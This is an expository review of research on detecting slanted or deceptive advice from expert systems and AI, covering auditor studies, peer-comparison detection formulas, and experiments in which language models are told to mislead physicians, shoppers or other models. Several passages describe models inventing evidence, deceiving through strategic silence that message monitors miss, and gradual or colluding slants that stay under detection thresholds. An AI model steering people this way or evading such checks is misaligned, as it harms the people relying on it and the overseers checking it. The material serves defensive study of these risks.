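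The method also depends on the deceiver having to move something heavy, which takes a towing crew and gives off heat. Changing 140 to 130 in a rule leaves no such physical evidence. Physical limits can still expose false inputs, such as a blood-pressure reading recorded when the patient was not in the building. The limits on tampering with a rule are mostly organizational, such as who had permission to edit it and who approved the change, and an insider with the right permissions can satisfy all of them.

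### Courand's alternatives to automatic detection

Courand stated without proof that automated detection of deception "is not feasible", but explained why two likely methods would fall short. The first is to weigh the evidence more carefully, using probabilities or a similar scheme. Courand objected that "a good deception is very plausibly received", so its evidence would score well. The second is to reason about what the enemy believes, what the enemy thinks the defender believes, and so on. There are too many possible beliefs to search, and even a correct guess would rule out few deceptions. Courand preferred to work out which deceptions were physically possible and only then ask what the enemy must believe.

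These are good reasons to doubt that software could detect an arbitrary deception from the evidence it already has. They apply less to narrow checks, such as comparing an installed rule with the approved version, which a computer can do without any theory of the enemy's beliefs.

Courand's main proposal was to give the expert system an explicit representation of deception. The submarine system models only honest servicing, so that is all it can find. If its designers added the decoy story as a second model, the system could report that the same sightings fit both. It could also investigate contradictions. If a satellite briefly recorded two heat sources in the bay, the original system might discard one as noise, but the expanded system could test whether the crew had switched off the decoy too late.

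Analysts could also divide the evidence, run the system on each part and compare the conclusions. Suppose a patient has blood-pressure readings from a clinic, a pharmacy and a home monitor. If the software recommends a drug based on the clinic's readings but not on either of the other sets, someone should check the clinic's cuff and how its readings get into the record. The difference may be innocent, because some patients' blood pressure rises when they see a doctor. This test won't find a slanted threshold, since every run uses the same rule.

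Courand wanted the system to model what each sensor can and cannot detect. It could then work out which steps of a deception would escape one sensor and which other sensor might record them. Deceptions that last for years should be easier to catch than single tricks, because the deceiver has to keep up with improving sensors and will probably make mistakes.

Courand planned two kinds of test. One would reconstruct deceptions from the Second World War to see whether analysts using the new tools could have uncovered them. The other would set a "red team" trying to deceive an expert system against a "blue team" that had the system and the tools. The experimenters would vary the quality of the sensors and how much the red team knew about the system. A vendor that slants its own product is like a red team that knows everything about the system. Even without that knowledge, the deceiver starts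 with an advantage, according to *Strategic Deception and Counterdeception* (Heuer, 1981), a review of psychological research that Courand consulted.

The Navy paid $500,000 for a second phase, which ran from July 1991 to August 1993. Its aim was to build a deception planner, a program that would devise deceptions against particular expert systems to find their weaknesses. The award record includes this aim but no results.

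### Asking whose goal an anomaly serves

Johnson's group borrowed an idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued that we predict what people will do by asking what they want and believe. Johnson, Grazioli and Jamal (1993), in *Fraud detection*, applied it to auditors, who have to judge accounts prepared by managers with goals of their own. Grazioli (1998), in *Errors in Detecting Financial Deception*, describes the resulting theory as four steps:

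1. The reader notices an anomaly, something that violates an expectation.
2. The reader looks for explanations, including the possibility that the provider manipulated the information to reach a goal.
3. The reader tests the explanations.
4. The reader combines the results into an overall judgement.

A doctor who attributed Practice Fusion's treatment menu to an outdated guideline would have stopped searching at the second step, but asking who would profit from the menu would have given the doctor a reason to continue.

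The theory also names the tactics a deceiver can use. *Types of Online Deception* lists seven, in the version that Grazioli and a colleague applied to the internet, next to an older list of six by Barton Whaley, a scholar of military deception whom Courand also consulted. Whaley divided them into ways of hiding what is real and ways of showing what is false. The clinical examples in this table are invented:

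| Tactic | What the deceiver does | Example in a clinic's software |
|---|---|---|
| Masking | Hides a crucial fact | An alert does not mention that a drug company paid for it |
| Dazzling | Makes the fact hard to find or take in | The funding notice is deep in the terms of use |
| Decoying | Draws attention elsewhere | A detailed pain questionnaire distracts from the drug menu after it |
| Mimicking | Copies something people trust | An advertisement has the layout of an official guideline |
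| Inventing | Makes something up | An alert cites a trial that never took place |
| Relabelling | Describes a real thing misleadingly | A vendor calls a sales campaign a study |
| Double play | Lets the victims think they are outwitting the deceiver | A "leaked" price list persuades a clinic that it is getting a bargain |

Grazioli's example of masking, in UVA Magazine's *Cyber Safe*, resembles the sponsored alert. The publisher of an investment newsletter takes advertising money from companies whose stocks it recommends, without telling its readers.

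### How many auditors and loan officers caught the fraud

The group's early evidence came from very few people. In *Effects of framing on auditor decisions* (1991), Johnson, Jamal and Berryman asked three expert and three novice auditors to think aloud while reviewing two real cases that the original auditors had got wrong. In one, managers had manipulated the company's income, and all six participants at first thought the company was growing. Only one expert and one novice, the two with experience in that industry, realized it was in decline and detected the fraud. The other case contained an honest error, a large overstatement of what customers owed, which all three experts found and all three novices missed.

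Expertise was enough to find the honest error, but finding the fraud seemed to require knowing what a normal company in that industry looks like. There were only six people and one case of each kind, however, so the difference could easily come from the particular cases.

In a larger study published in 2001, the group gave four cases to each of 24 partners in international accounting firms. The partners did not know that all four companies had committed fraud. Many missed it, and only a few were consistently successful. Auditors seldom meet fraud at work, so the researchers suggested that the successful partners were using skills they had learned from deception in everyday life. They blamed the failures on gaps in the accounting knowledge needed to apply those skills.

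The researchers also wrote a computer program that followed the theory, and it detected the frauds. When they added each partner's errors to it, the altered versions matched 84 of the 96 results, or 88%. This is weaker support than it sounds, because the researchers had taken the errors from those same results. An independent test would have used the altered versions to predict how the partners would do on new cases.

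Grazioli's study shows more clearly where detection fails. Eighteen loan officers at a large American bank, with an average of 15 years in the financial industry, each assessed the credit risk of a company applying for a $5 million loan. They too thought aloud. The applications came from real companies that had made themselves look more profitable than they were, for instance by overstating the price of their inventory or inventing assets. Four officers recognized that the application was misleading, six judged the company a sound borrower, and eight concluded that it was in economic difficulty. Those eight misunderstood the problem, but they lowered the company's credit rating, which would have given the bank some protection.

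The officers missed or quickly dismissed 24 of the 48 manipulated items. They misinterpreted 15 of the 24 they did notice, accepting ten as true and taking five as signs of real business trouble. The officers who caught the deception made 0.18 errors of interpretation per opportunity, compared with 0.91 for the rest. Part of that gap follows from the definitions, since an officer who never considers manipulation can't conclude that an application is misleading. The two groups did not differ significantly in how often they overlooked the items, which is more informative. Pointing out more anomalies might therefore achieve little if readers keep finding innocent explanations for them, though a comparison with only four successful officers could miss a real difference.

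### Whether prompting suspicion helps

If people fail because they don't think of deception, reminding them to consider it should help. *The Effect of an Intentional Strategy and Forming Expectations on Auditors’ Identification*, Simon's 2008 dissertation, was the first controlled test of this idea with auditors. Simon prompted some of them to connect warning signs and odd figures with the goals of the client's managers. Suppose a company raises many customers' credit limits but sets aside no extra money for unpaid bills. An auditor who knows that the managers want to report another year of rising profits may suspect that they are selling to risky customers and hiding the likely losses.

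The prompted auditors identified more of the ways in which fraud was actually likely, without listing more possibilities overall. This suggests that the prompt did more than make them suspicious of everything. The participants were less experienced than the partners in the earlier studies, so the method doesn't seem to require a partner's expertise. Simon also predicted that the prompt would help auditors more if they had to write down in advance what figures they expected, but found no such effect. In a later study described by the University of Illinois, veteran auditors' accuracy at spotting fraud rose from 43% to 70% when researchers told them to listen for signs of negative emotion as chief executives answered analysts' questions.

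In *Inside the Fence*, Biros, George and Zmud (2005) tested people who relied on manipulated data in an organization's information system. Ordinary classroom training made no difference. Warning people that the data might be poor improved detection, and adding training just before the task improved it further but also led to more false alarms. Even the best participants found only 25% of the manipulated data.

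All the companies in the 2001 study had committed fraud, so it could not have revealed false alarms, which matter most where deception is rare. An auditor who called every company fraudulent would have had a perfect score.

### Applying the theories to advice software

Neither group tested its theory on a working system that was giving slanted advice. Courand had designs rather than a working system, and the auditors and loan officers were judging documents from companies. The loan officers used decision-support software, but it did not highlight suspicious figures or suggest deception as an explanation. Grazioli recommended adding both functions. That makes sense when the applicant is the suspect and the bank controls the software. A hospital that suspects its vendor would have to put them in a separate program, because the vendor could leave its own products out of the search.

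Doctors are also less able than auditors to ask whose goal an anomaly serves. An auditor knows who prepared the accounts and can usually guess why they might want to report higher profits, but a doctor reading an alert seldom knows this about its source. A hospital committee with access to the vendor's records could ask the question more easily. It could examine each rule once, which is far less work than building a story like Courand's for every recommendation.

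Intelligence analysts have combined the two approaches. *Midway Revisited* (Stech and Elsässer, 2004) used the model from Johnson's 2001 study to organize a procedure for detecting military deception. The analyst lists the enemy's possible courses of action, including deceptive ones, and estimates how likely each piece of evidence would be under each one. The procedure treats anomalies caused by faulty sensors or processing separately from those caused by deception. That year, Santos and Johnson also proposed using peer comparison to automate the first of the four detection steps.

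## Simulation studies that check each system against its peers

Peer comparison drops the usual assumption of good faith. In *On Deception Detection in Multiagent Systems*, Santos and Li (2010) consider this assumption rarely valid in the real world. Eugene Santos worked on the method from 2004 to about 2020, first with Gregory Johnson and then with Deqing Li. Santos and Johnson wanted software that would detect, classify and correct attempts at deception.

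The detection step requires only other sources whose past answers correlated with those of the suspected source, so it works without knowing the right answer or a motive. Santos and Johnson took the idea from collaborative filtering, which online shops use to predict what a customer will like from the ratings of customers with similar tastes. If a customer who has always shared those tastes gives one star to a film the others all loved, that rating is unusual. Peer comparison treats advice systems as the customers and their conclusions as the ratings.

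### Predicting what a system should answer

The experiments mostly use simulated sources, each of which is a Bayesian network. A Bayesian network is a diagram of statements, such as "the patient has pneumonia" and "the patient has a fever", joined by links that give the probability of one statement when another is true. When someone enters a fact, the program recalculates the probabilities of the other statements. An experimenter can create many simulated experts that reason similarly but not identically by slightly changing the probabilities in one network.

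The method has four steps:

1. Record the answers that several sources gave to the same past cases.
2. Calculate how closely each pair of sources agrees, as a correlation between −1 and 1.
3. In a new case, predict one source's answer from the answers of its peers.
4. Compare the prediction with the real answer, and flag the answer if the gap is much larger than past gaps.

For the third step, Li and Santos used GroupLens, a formula that Paul Resnick and colleagues published in 1994 for recommending internet news articles. If *r* is a peer's correlation with the source being checked, then

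predicted answer = source's own mean + sum of [*r* × (peer's answer − peer's mean)] / sum of |*r*|.

The calculation starts from the source's own mean, so a system that scores every patient high does not look suspicious for that reason alone. Peers that have tracked the source most closely get the most weight.

Suppose four diagnostic systems score, from 0 to 10, how much a patient needs a certain drug. A hospital has their scores for five past patients and wants to check system A.

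| System | Patient 1 | Patient 2 | Patient 3 | Patient 4 | Patient 5 | Mean | Correlation with A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 4 | 4 | – |
| B | 3 | 6 | 7 | 9 | 5 | 6 | 0.95 |
| C | 3 | 1 | 7 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 0.60 |
| D | 4 | 8 | 2 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

For a sixth patient, B gives a score of 4, which is two points below its mean, and C gives a 3, one point below its mean. D's score makes no difference because its weight is zero. The prediction for A is

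4 + [0.95 × (−2) + 0.60 × (−1)] / (0.95 + 0.60) = 4 − 2.5 / 1.55 ≈ 2.4.

If A gives a 7, its score is 4.6 points above the prediction. For the five past patients, the formula's errors in predicting A's score were all less than one point, with a standard deviation of 0.74, so the new gap is about six standard deviations. With an alarm threshold of three standard deviations, or 2.22 points, the hospital would investigate. A score of 4 would pass because it is only 1.6 points above the prediction.

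Five patients are enough to show the arithmetic but far too few for real use. The hospital should also measure past misses on patients it did not use to calculate the correlations, or the formula will look more accurate than it is. The alarm means only that A's answer is unexpected, and A may have detected something that B and C missed.

### A simulated witness

Li and Santos (2012), in *Argument Formation in the Reasoning Process*, tried the method on simulated court testimony. They took a case from a Hong Kong television drama, in which a witness makes a false accusation, and represented the witness's beliefs as a Bayesian network of 16 statements. They preferred fiction because, with real cases and laboratory surveys, researchers either can't be sure who lied or know too little about how the liar reasoned.

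They also built a network for an honest witness whose accusation is true. Both witnesses' networks had the same probabilities on every link, representing shared common sense, and differed only in the starting probabilities of two facts. This made the test harder because the deceiver's story closely resembled an honest person's.

Li and Santos produced the lie by entering the deceiver's desired conclusion as if it were an established fact, then using the network to calculate the rest. This follows their theory that a liar chooses the conclusion first and then finds statements to support it. They converted each resulting probability to true, false or unknown. Four undisputed facts stayed fixed. Nine of the other 12 statements differed from what the same witness would have said honestly.

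The peers were 29 honest agents: 19 altered copies of the deceiver's network and 10 of the honest witness's. Li and Santos ran every network 100 times on different sets of facts, with nobody lying, to build a record. They then used the peers to predict each statement in the deceptive story.

With a threshold of three standard deviations, the method flagged eight of the nine altered statements and missed the ninth, which scored 2.93. The three unaltered statements scored between 0 and 0.48, so none were falsely flagged.

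The separation is clear, but three honest statements in one story are too few to establish a false-alarm rate. If prediction errors followed a bell curve, the error for an honest statement would exceed three standard deviations about 0.27% of the time. A recommendation with 12 such statements would then have roughly a 3% chance of at least one false alarm. In the earlier hospital example, more than 300 of the 9,990 honest recommendations would be flagged. The hospital could reduce that number by ignoring recommendations with only one or two flagged statements, since this deceiver had eight.

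### Telling a lie from a mistake

Honest errors would also cause departures from the prediction, so Li and Santos looked for patterns that only deception would produce. For comparison, they simulated misinformed stories by adding random errors to a network's output.

The deceiver's large changes were in statements strongly linked to others, while statements at the edge of the network stayed the same. A liar who changes one statement has to adjust related ones to keep the story coherent, whereas a random error changes one statement without adjusting the rest. If a typing error makes a display show a blood pressure of 164 instead of 146, the stroke risk beside it may still be the one for 146. Someone using the false reading to sell a drug would want the risk to match.

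Another pattern is the correlation between two measures, inconsistency and implausibility. Inconsistency is how far a statement departs from what the speaker's peers predict. Implausibility, which Li and Santos call "untruthfulness", is how far it departs from what honest people who reach the same conclusion would say. The correlation was about −0.52 in the deceptive story and between 0.31 and 0.98 in the misinformed stories.

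The liar changes the statements that seem important, and these sound like an honest accuser's. The implausible statements are ones the liar did not think to change. This witness, for instance, still described the accused as new to the club where the events began, although the accusation made more sense if he was a regular. Random errors are not chosen to make a story believable, so the further one moves a statement from what the speaker would normally say, the less sense the statement tends to make.

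The negative correlation, however, depends on that statement and one other neglected detail. Leaving those two out of the 12 published pairs of values changes the correlation from −0.52 to about +0.35, which is within the range for random error. A deceiver who had fixed both would therefore have looked like someone making mistakes. The most implausible statement was also only 1.59 standard deviations from what honest accusers said, so an auditor who checked implausibility alone, with the same threshold of three, would have flagged nothing.

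The last pattern is that a deceiver's changes serve a goal. Li and Santos used the honest record to work out which value of each altered statement best fitted the speaker's conclusion and the undisputed facts. Six of the seven altered statements they tested in the deceptive story had that value, compared with none of the three in a misinformed story. A liar chooses values that support the conclusion, which random errors do only by chance. Three statements are very few, but they observed the same result in most of their other random samples.

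A more serious weakness of all three tests is that many honest mistakes are not random. If the witness had mistakenly believed the accusation, the network would have received the same false premise and produced the same story, with the same nine statements changed. Li and Santos accept that reasoning from a supposition can look exactly like reasoning from a genuine belief.

Like that sincere witness, a developer who wrongly believes that a drug prevents strokes reasons honestly from a false premise. A faulty unit conversion in a program has the same effect. The patterns can distinguish deception from scattered noise, but not from an honest mistake at the start of the reasoning. To tell those two apart, someone still has to find out where the premise came from.

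### More deceivers and human data

In 2010, Santos and Li examined how different factors affect the detection rate and judged the method effective. They also ran preliminary tests on systems with more than one deceiver. They argued for automation because people detect lies only slightly better than chance and improve little with training.

Li and Santos later moved from simulated data to data from people. *Dartmouth Engineers Develop New Way to Know Liars' Intent* (Bonette, 2019) reports that they used a 2009 survey of 100 people's opinions on controversial topics and a 2011 collection of 800 real and 400 fictitious reviews of 20 hotels. Santos said that, as far as they knew, theirs was the only algorithm that both detects deception and separates malicious acts from benign ones. But the algorithm needs enough of a speaker's past arguments to measure a departure from them.

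The fake reviews show how easily that requirement can go unmet. They probably come from a collection described in Science News' *In online reviews, patterns in vocabulary can betray deceit*, for which Myle Ott and colleagues asked 400 people to write one fake review each. When someone has written only one review, it can be compared only with other people's reviews. Ott's group identified the fakes with nearly 90% accuracy from patterns in the writing alone. That is a high standard for a method based on reasoning to meet, although word patterns would not help detect an alert whose only dishonest feature is the number 130.

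In The Dartmouth's *Thayer researchers develop method of detecting lies* (2019), Santos said the work was still largely theoretical because computers could not yet reliably extract the arguments from a story and because it was hard to collect enough data from people who deceive. Language models have since made the extraction much easier, and it is unnecessary for a diagnostic system that reports a score. The shortage of known deceptions is harder to fix. A hospital measuring how often peer comparison works would have very few confirmed cases of slanted advice to try it on.

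### When the record is slanted too

Li and Santos assumed that the training data contained no deception. The GroupLens formula relies heavily on this assumption because it treats the source's own mean as normal. Suppose system A's owner had added three points to every score from the start. A's mean would be 7 instead of 4, and the prediction for the sixth patient would be 5.4 instead of 2.4, so a slanted score of 5.4 would match it. If an honest employee then removed the slant, A's score would be 2.4, which would set off the alarm.

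Practice Fusion's pain alert favoured its sponsor from the day it went live, so there was no honest period to learn from. Peer comparison is better suited to a system that someone tampers with after years of honest use. Even then, the person tampering can go slowly. A rise of one point is well inside the limit, and if the hospital keeps adding recent answers to the record, the mean will gradually rise, so a further one-point rise can also stay within the limit. Brendan Nyhan, a professor of government who studies misinformation, made the general point in The Dartmouth's article that people work out what a detector checks and change their approach.

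Two deceptive systems can keep each other from being detected. Suppose B's owner is also being paid to promote the drug, and B gives the sixth patient an 8 instead of a 4. The prediction for A rises from 2.4 to 4.84. A's score of 7 is now only 2.16 points above the prediction, just inside the limit of 2.22. C's honest score of 3 still counts, but its weight is 0.60 against B's 0.95, so it can't trigger the alarm by itself.

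Yu and Singh (2003) instead used reputation to deal with dishonest sources. In their simulations, an agent decides how far to trust another by combining reports from several witnesses, some of whom deliberately give false ratings. They adapted the weighted majority technique, in which all witnesses start with equal influence and lose some whenever a report proves wrong. This can correct for a source that was dishonest from the start, as long as the truth eventually emerges. In medicine that may take years or never happen, as when a patient recovers and nobody learns whether the drug was necessary. A source can also earn a good reputation on routine cases, then use it to mislead when a sale is at stake.

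### One deceptive member in a group of language models

Developers now build groups of language models that read each other's answers and produce a joint one, and they usually assume that every member acts in good faith. Wolf, Yoon and Bogunovic (2025), in *This Is Your Doge, If It Please You*, tested what happens when one member deceives. In each group of seven, three models answered a question, three more read those answers and wrote improved ones, and a final model combined the improved answers.

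On 805 general questions, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters working alone won 38.1% of comparisons with an older GPT-4 model, after a correction for answer length. As the final member of an honest group, it won 49.2%. When the researchers told one of the three models in the middle layer to argue for the opposite conclusion and allowed it to invent evidence, the rate fell to 37.9%, slightly below that of the Llama model alone. In a slightly different group, the rate fell from 48.3% with no deceivers to 43.8% with one, 38.1% with two and 24.7% with three.

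The damage was greater when members had to rely on each other for facts. In a reading test with four possible answers, each adviser saw a different part of a passage and the final model saw none of it. An honest group was right 92.8% of the time, but one deceiver in the middle layer reduced this to 44.3%. The final model scored 37.9% when it guessed without advisers or the passage. A doctor is in a similar position when relying on software to summarize a long record that nobody has time to read.

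The reading test also compared something like an honest mistake with something like a lie. Wolf and colleagues gave some advisers a wrong answer as though it were correct, so they argued for it unknowingly. They told others to argue for the wrong answer and against the right one, inventing support if necessary. When all the advisers could see the whole passage, a group with no mistaken or deceptive advisers scored 97.4%. Three mistaken advisers reduced that to 78.6%, and three deceivers in the same positions reduced it to 39.2%. The deceivers did more harm because they also argued against the right answer.

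The researchers then tried to remove the deceiver without knowing which member it was. In the reading test, their most successful defence was to convert the middle layer's answers into numbers representing their meaning, sort them into two clusters, and discard the smaller one, which raised accuracy from 44% back to 82%. Accuracy reached only 55% when they kept every answer and told the final model which cluster each belonged to. On the general questions, discarding the smaller cluster restored the full benefit of the group.

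Clustering the members' current answers doesn't rely on their past records, so a record that was slanted from the start can't distort the comparison. But it penalizes any member that disagrees. With three answers and two clusters, one answer ends up alone and is discarded even if every member is honest. The discarded answer could be the correct diagnosis of a rare disease. Wolf and colleagues tested these defences against a single deceiver. If two of the three members gave the same false answer, clustering would tend to discard the honest one.

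A deceptive member may also give no response. *The Structure of Deception in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), a master's thesis at Carnegie Mellon University, found that some goals led language models to deceive by strategic silence, which a monitor that classifies messages cannot observe. Silence is less of a problem for the GroupLens method if the hospital records it as an answer. For example, if A usually warns when B and C do, but shows no alert when they both warn about a drug, the method can measure that difference just as it can measure a high score.

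### Peers that make the same mistakes

The formula needs peers that correlate with the system it is checking, but systems may correlate because they learned from the same source. Suppose A, B and C all follow one guideline, and its authors slant it so that each system scores the sixth patient three points higher. The prediction for A also rises by three, so the check raises no alarm. System D doesn't use the guideline and could have exposed the change, but the formula gives it no weight.

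Different language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models' answers to a multiple-choice test with three wrong options per question. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choices. In a separate set of 349 models, with more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

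Models from the same company agreed more often on these two tests, which is easy to allow for. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies, and this is harder to allow for. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two. A hospital that bought both could easily mistake their answers for two independent opinions.

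Forecasts show the same tendency. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions that had since been settled. The correlations between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, so the models tended to be wrong about the same questions and in the same direction. Overlapping training data is one likely reason, and similar methods of training on human feedback may be another.

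The effect on a second opinion can be calculated. If two systems wrongly accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their errors have correlation *ρ*, then Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the share of false claims that both accept as

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* √[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)].

If one system accepts 10% of false claims, another accepts 5%, and their errors are uncorrelated, 0.5% of false claims are accepted by both. With a correlation of 0.3, that share rises to about 2.5%, although neither system has become less accurate. The maximum is 5%, which occurs when the other system also accepts every false claim that the better system accepts.

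Choosing models from different families helped only modestly. Across 15 models, Gorbett and colleagues found that it lowered the correlation between errors, judged from the models' internal activations, from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and it rose slightly when they read the activations another way. They also cite a 2026 result by Kohli, in which a panel of nine leading models acting as judges provided only about as much information as two independent judges would.

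Researchers can find some shared errors without knowing the right answer. Gorbett and colleagues asked models to judge pairs of opposite claims, such as "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" and the same sentence with "larger". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one, so two models that accept both share an error. A hospital could do the same with "this dose is safe for this patient" and "this dose is unsafe for this patient". The test misses any model that accepts the false claim and rejects the true one, as a competent deceiver would.

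These studies measured mistakes rather than deliberate slants, but a slant in shared training data or a shared guideline could spread in the same way. Before comparing systems, a hospital needs to ask each vendor which guidelines, data and underlying model its product uses. The hospital may also have no peers to compare, since it will often have only one system for a given job. Running the same few hundred test patients through a rival's product would be cheaper than buying a second system. For a patient whose treatment depends on the answer, a new blood-pressure reading is a better check than a third language model, because the reading doesn't depend on training text that the models may share.

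## Experiments on whether people notice advice designed to mislead them

A hospital with only one system for a job has no other system to compare it with, so the doctor who reads the advice is often the last check on it. Until recently, most experiments tested how doctors respond to software mistakes. In the autumn of 2026, two groups published randomized experiments in which the software had a hidden goal, one with physicians and the other with members of the public.

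### Physicians advised by a hostile model

Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues (2026), in *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence*, recruited 225 physicians with expertise in neurocritical care, the intensive treatment of severe illness or injury of the brain and nerves. The physicians came from 42 countries and eight clinical disciplines. They made a series of diagnostic and treatment decisions about anonymized neurocritical care cases with the help of a conversational AI model.

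Every physician used the same model under two sets of instructions without knowing it. In one set, the model was instructed to steer the physician towards harmful choices, and in the other, towards correct ones. Expert consensus determined which were which. The model tried to influence 2,485 of the physicians' decisions.

| | Model steering towards correct choices | Model steering towards harmful choices |
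|---|---|---|
| Harmful decisions | 2% | 49% |
| Correct decisions | 83% | 25% |
| Physicians who made at least one harmful decision | 21 of 225 | 190 of 225 |

After statistical adjustment, the difference in harmful decisions was 47 percentage points (95% confidence interval: 43 to 51). Each physician worked under both conditions, so the difference can't be due to weaker doctors being assigned the hostile model.

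Of the 190 physicians who made a harmful decision with the hostile model, 141 reported nothing unusual about it. The other 49 did, but a physician might do so because of one strange answer, which an honest model can also give. Only two physicians reported suspecting systematic steering or manipulation. More may have had doubts they did not report.

The 47-point difference is between two models that both steered physicians, one of them toward the right answer. Physicians working alone would probably make more harmful decisions than those guided to the right answer, so the increase in harm compared with having no AI may be smaller than 47 points. The harmful-decision rate also includes physicians who would have chosen wrongly without advice, so subtracting it from 100% doesn't give the share who resisted the misleading advice.

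Some physicians seem to have resisted much better than others. If each physician faced about eleven of these decisions, split evenly between the two conditions, and every decision with the hostile model had the same 49% chance of being harmful, only five or six of the 225 would have made no harmful decisions with it, but 35 did. Some of the 35 may have faced fewer or easier decisions. Barrit and colleagues found no clear sign that clinical experience protected physicians.

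### Automation bias and experience

That finding differs from earlier work on automation bias, which researchers first described in aviation and later found in clinical decision support. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms after being shown suggested ratings they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

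| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was correct | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When given a wrong suggestion, the most experienced radiologists were more than twice as likely as the least experienced to get the answer right, though they still got more than half of these cases wrong. Barrit and colleagues may have found no similar advantage because all their physicians already knew the field. Conversation may also have mattered, because a chat model can respond to a doctor's doubts with further arguments, whereas a wrong rating on a mammogram stays the same.

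*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that users defer more to a system as its output becomes harder to verify independently, and that junior trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong output more often. A doctor in a long conversation with a model has many statements to verify, and may have accepted several before having to make a decision.

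Physicians do not always follow bad advice. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) gave 228 US critical care physicians advice on six difficult treatment decisions for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The advice came from a real AI system whose recommendations were worse in complex cases. Physicians who received its simple recommendations chose the best treatment in 56.3% of decisions. They would have chosen it in only 31.8% if they had always followed the system. The researchers think weak advice prompted the physicians to reconsider their own assessment.

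This system's errors were unintentional, and nobody had designed it to persuade, whereas Barrit's hostile model promoted a particular wrong choice in conversation. The two experiments also used different patients and different measures of success, so the difference between their results does not measure the effect of hostility. But they suggest that how well a doctor corrects ordinary errors is a poor predictor of how well that doctor would resist deliberate deception. The tests on groups of language models are consistent with this, since deceptive members did more damage than mistaken ones.

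### Lay people who called the misaligned adviser helpful

The experiment on the public used decisions that need no special training. Sabour, Liu and colleagues described it in a 2025 preprint, *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, and the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences published a revised version in September 2026. The 233 participants each considered three hypothetical situations. Some chose a fitness tracker, a weight-loss medication and an online clothes shop. The others chose how to deal with low self-esteem, a conflict with a close friend and criticism at work.

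Each situation had one best option and three inferior ones. For the purchases, the inferior options were a product that probably did not exist, one that was over budget, and one with a low initial price but expensive subscription fees. Participants rated each option from 1 to 10, discussed the options with an AI adviser for at least ten turns, and then rated them again.

The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three advisers, all based on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. The first was neutral and designed to serve the user. The second had a hidden goal of promoting one of the inferior options. The third had the same goal and a list of established psychological tactics. All three received some information about the participant's personality from a questionnaire.

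According to Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026), a summary of the published version, the hidden goal multiplied the odds of preferring the inferior option by roughly five to eight. For example, if 20% of people would otherwise prefer that option, multiplying the odds by five would change them from 1 to 4 to 5 to 4, or 56% of people. The observed shift was up to 38 percentage points for purchases and 20 for emotional decisions.

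Users of the neutral adviser also switched to a harmful option in 28.3% of their purchase decisions, compared with 61.4% for users of the adviser that had only a hidden goal, according to the preprint's results. The preprint's abstract gives 35.8% and 62.3%, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain. With either set of figures, a user's switch to a worse choice is weak evidence that the adviser was hostile, because many users of the neutral adviser also switched.

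The researchers did not ask participants whether they suspected an ulterior motive, but some mentioned it in their comments. The group sizes and percentages in the preprint imply these numbers:

| Decisions and adviser | Called the adviser helpful | Mentioned signs of a hidden motive |
|---|---|---|
| Purchases, neutral | 39 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| Purchases, hidden goal | 33 of 38 | 5 of 38 |
| Purchases, hidden goal and tactics | 30 of 38 | 11 of 38 |
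| Emotional, neutral | 34 of 39 | 1 of 39 |
| Emotional, hidden goal | 32 of 37 | 3 of 37 |
| Emotional, hidden goal and tactics | 31 of 41 | 4 of 41 |

Of the 154 people with a misaligned adviser, 126 (82%) called it helpful, compared with 92% of those with the neutral adviser. A hospital that surveyed its doctors would have only one of these figures, and 82% satisfaction would look like a success. The physician Azra Bihorac raises the same doubt in Nonalgorithmic about what hospitals learn from satisfaction surveys.

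Giving the adviser a list of psychological tactics did not reliably change more decisions. It may have made the adviser's hidden motive easier to notice, since 11 people mentioned one in the purchase scenarios, compared with five when the adviser had no list. The groups were small, so this difference could be chance. If the difference is real, a deceiver would do better without the list, and tools that look for recognizable tactics would be less useful. However, the adviser without a list may have used some of the same tactics unprompted.

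About 15% of shoppers with a misaligned adviser mentioned a possible motive, while under 1% of Barrit's physicians suspected steering. This difference does not show that shoppers are better than doctors at detecting deception, because shoppers expect sales talk and can notice that an option is far over budget without medical knowledge. The researchers also counted different things, and it takes less to suspect that an adviser has a motive than to suspect systematic manipulation. About a quarter of the physicians who made harmful decisions had noticed something unusual.

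### Why seeing the outcomes did not help

Neither experiment let people learn from the results of their decisions over time. A doctor who follows bad advice might notice that patients are not getting better. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested this with 223 physicians in two online experiments. Their software gave wrong advice but had no hidden goal, so the advice was misinformation.

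The physicians imagined treating a rare, fictitious disease with a drug that had not yet been proved effective. They saw 60 patients one at a time. An AI system had labelled 30 of them highly sensitive to the drug and the other 30 less sensitive. For each patient, the physicians decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. Afterwards they rated the drug's effectiveness for each type of patient from 0 to 100.

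The patients' labels had no bearing on recovery in either experiment. In the first, which included 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, so the researchers took the 50-point difference as the correct rating for both labelled groups. In the second, with 118 physicians, 70% recovered with or without the drug, so the correct rating was zero.

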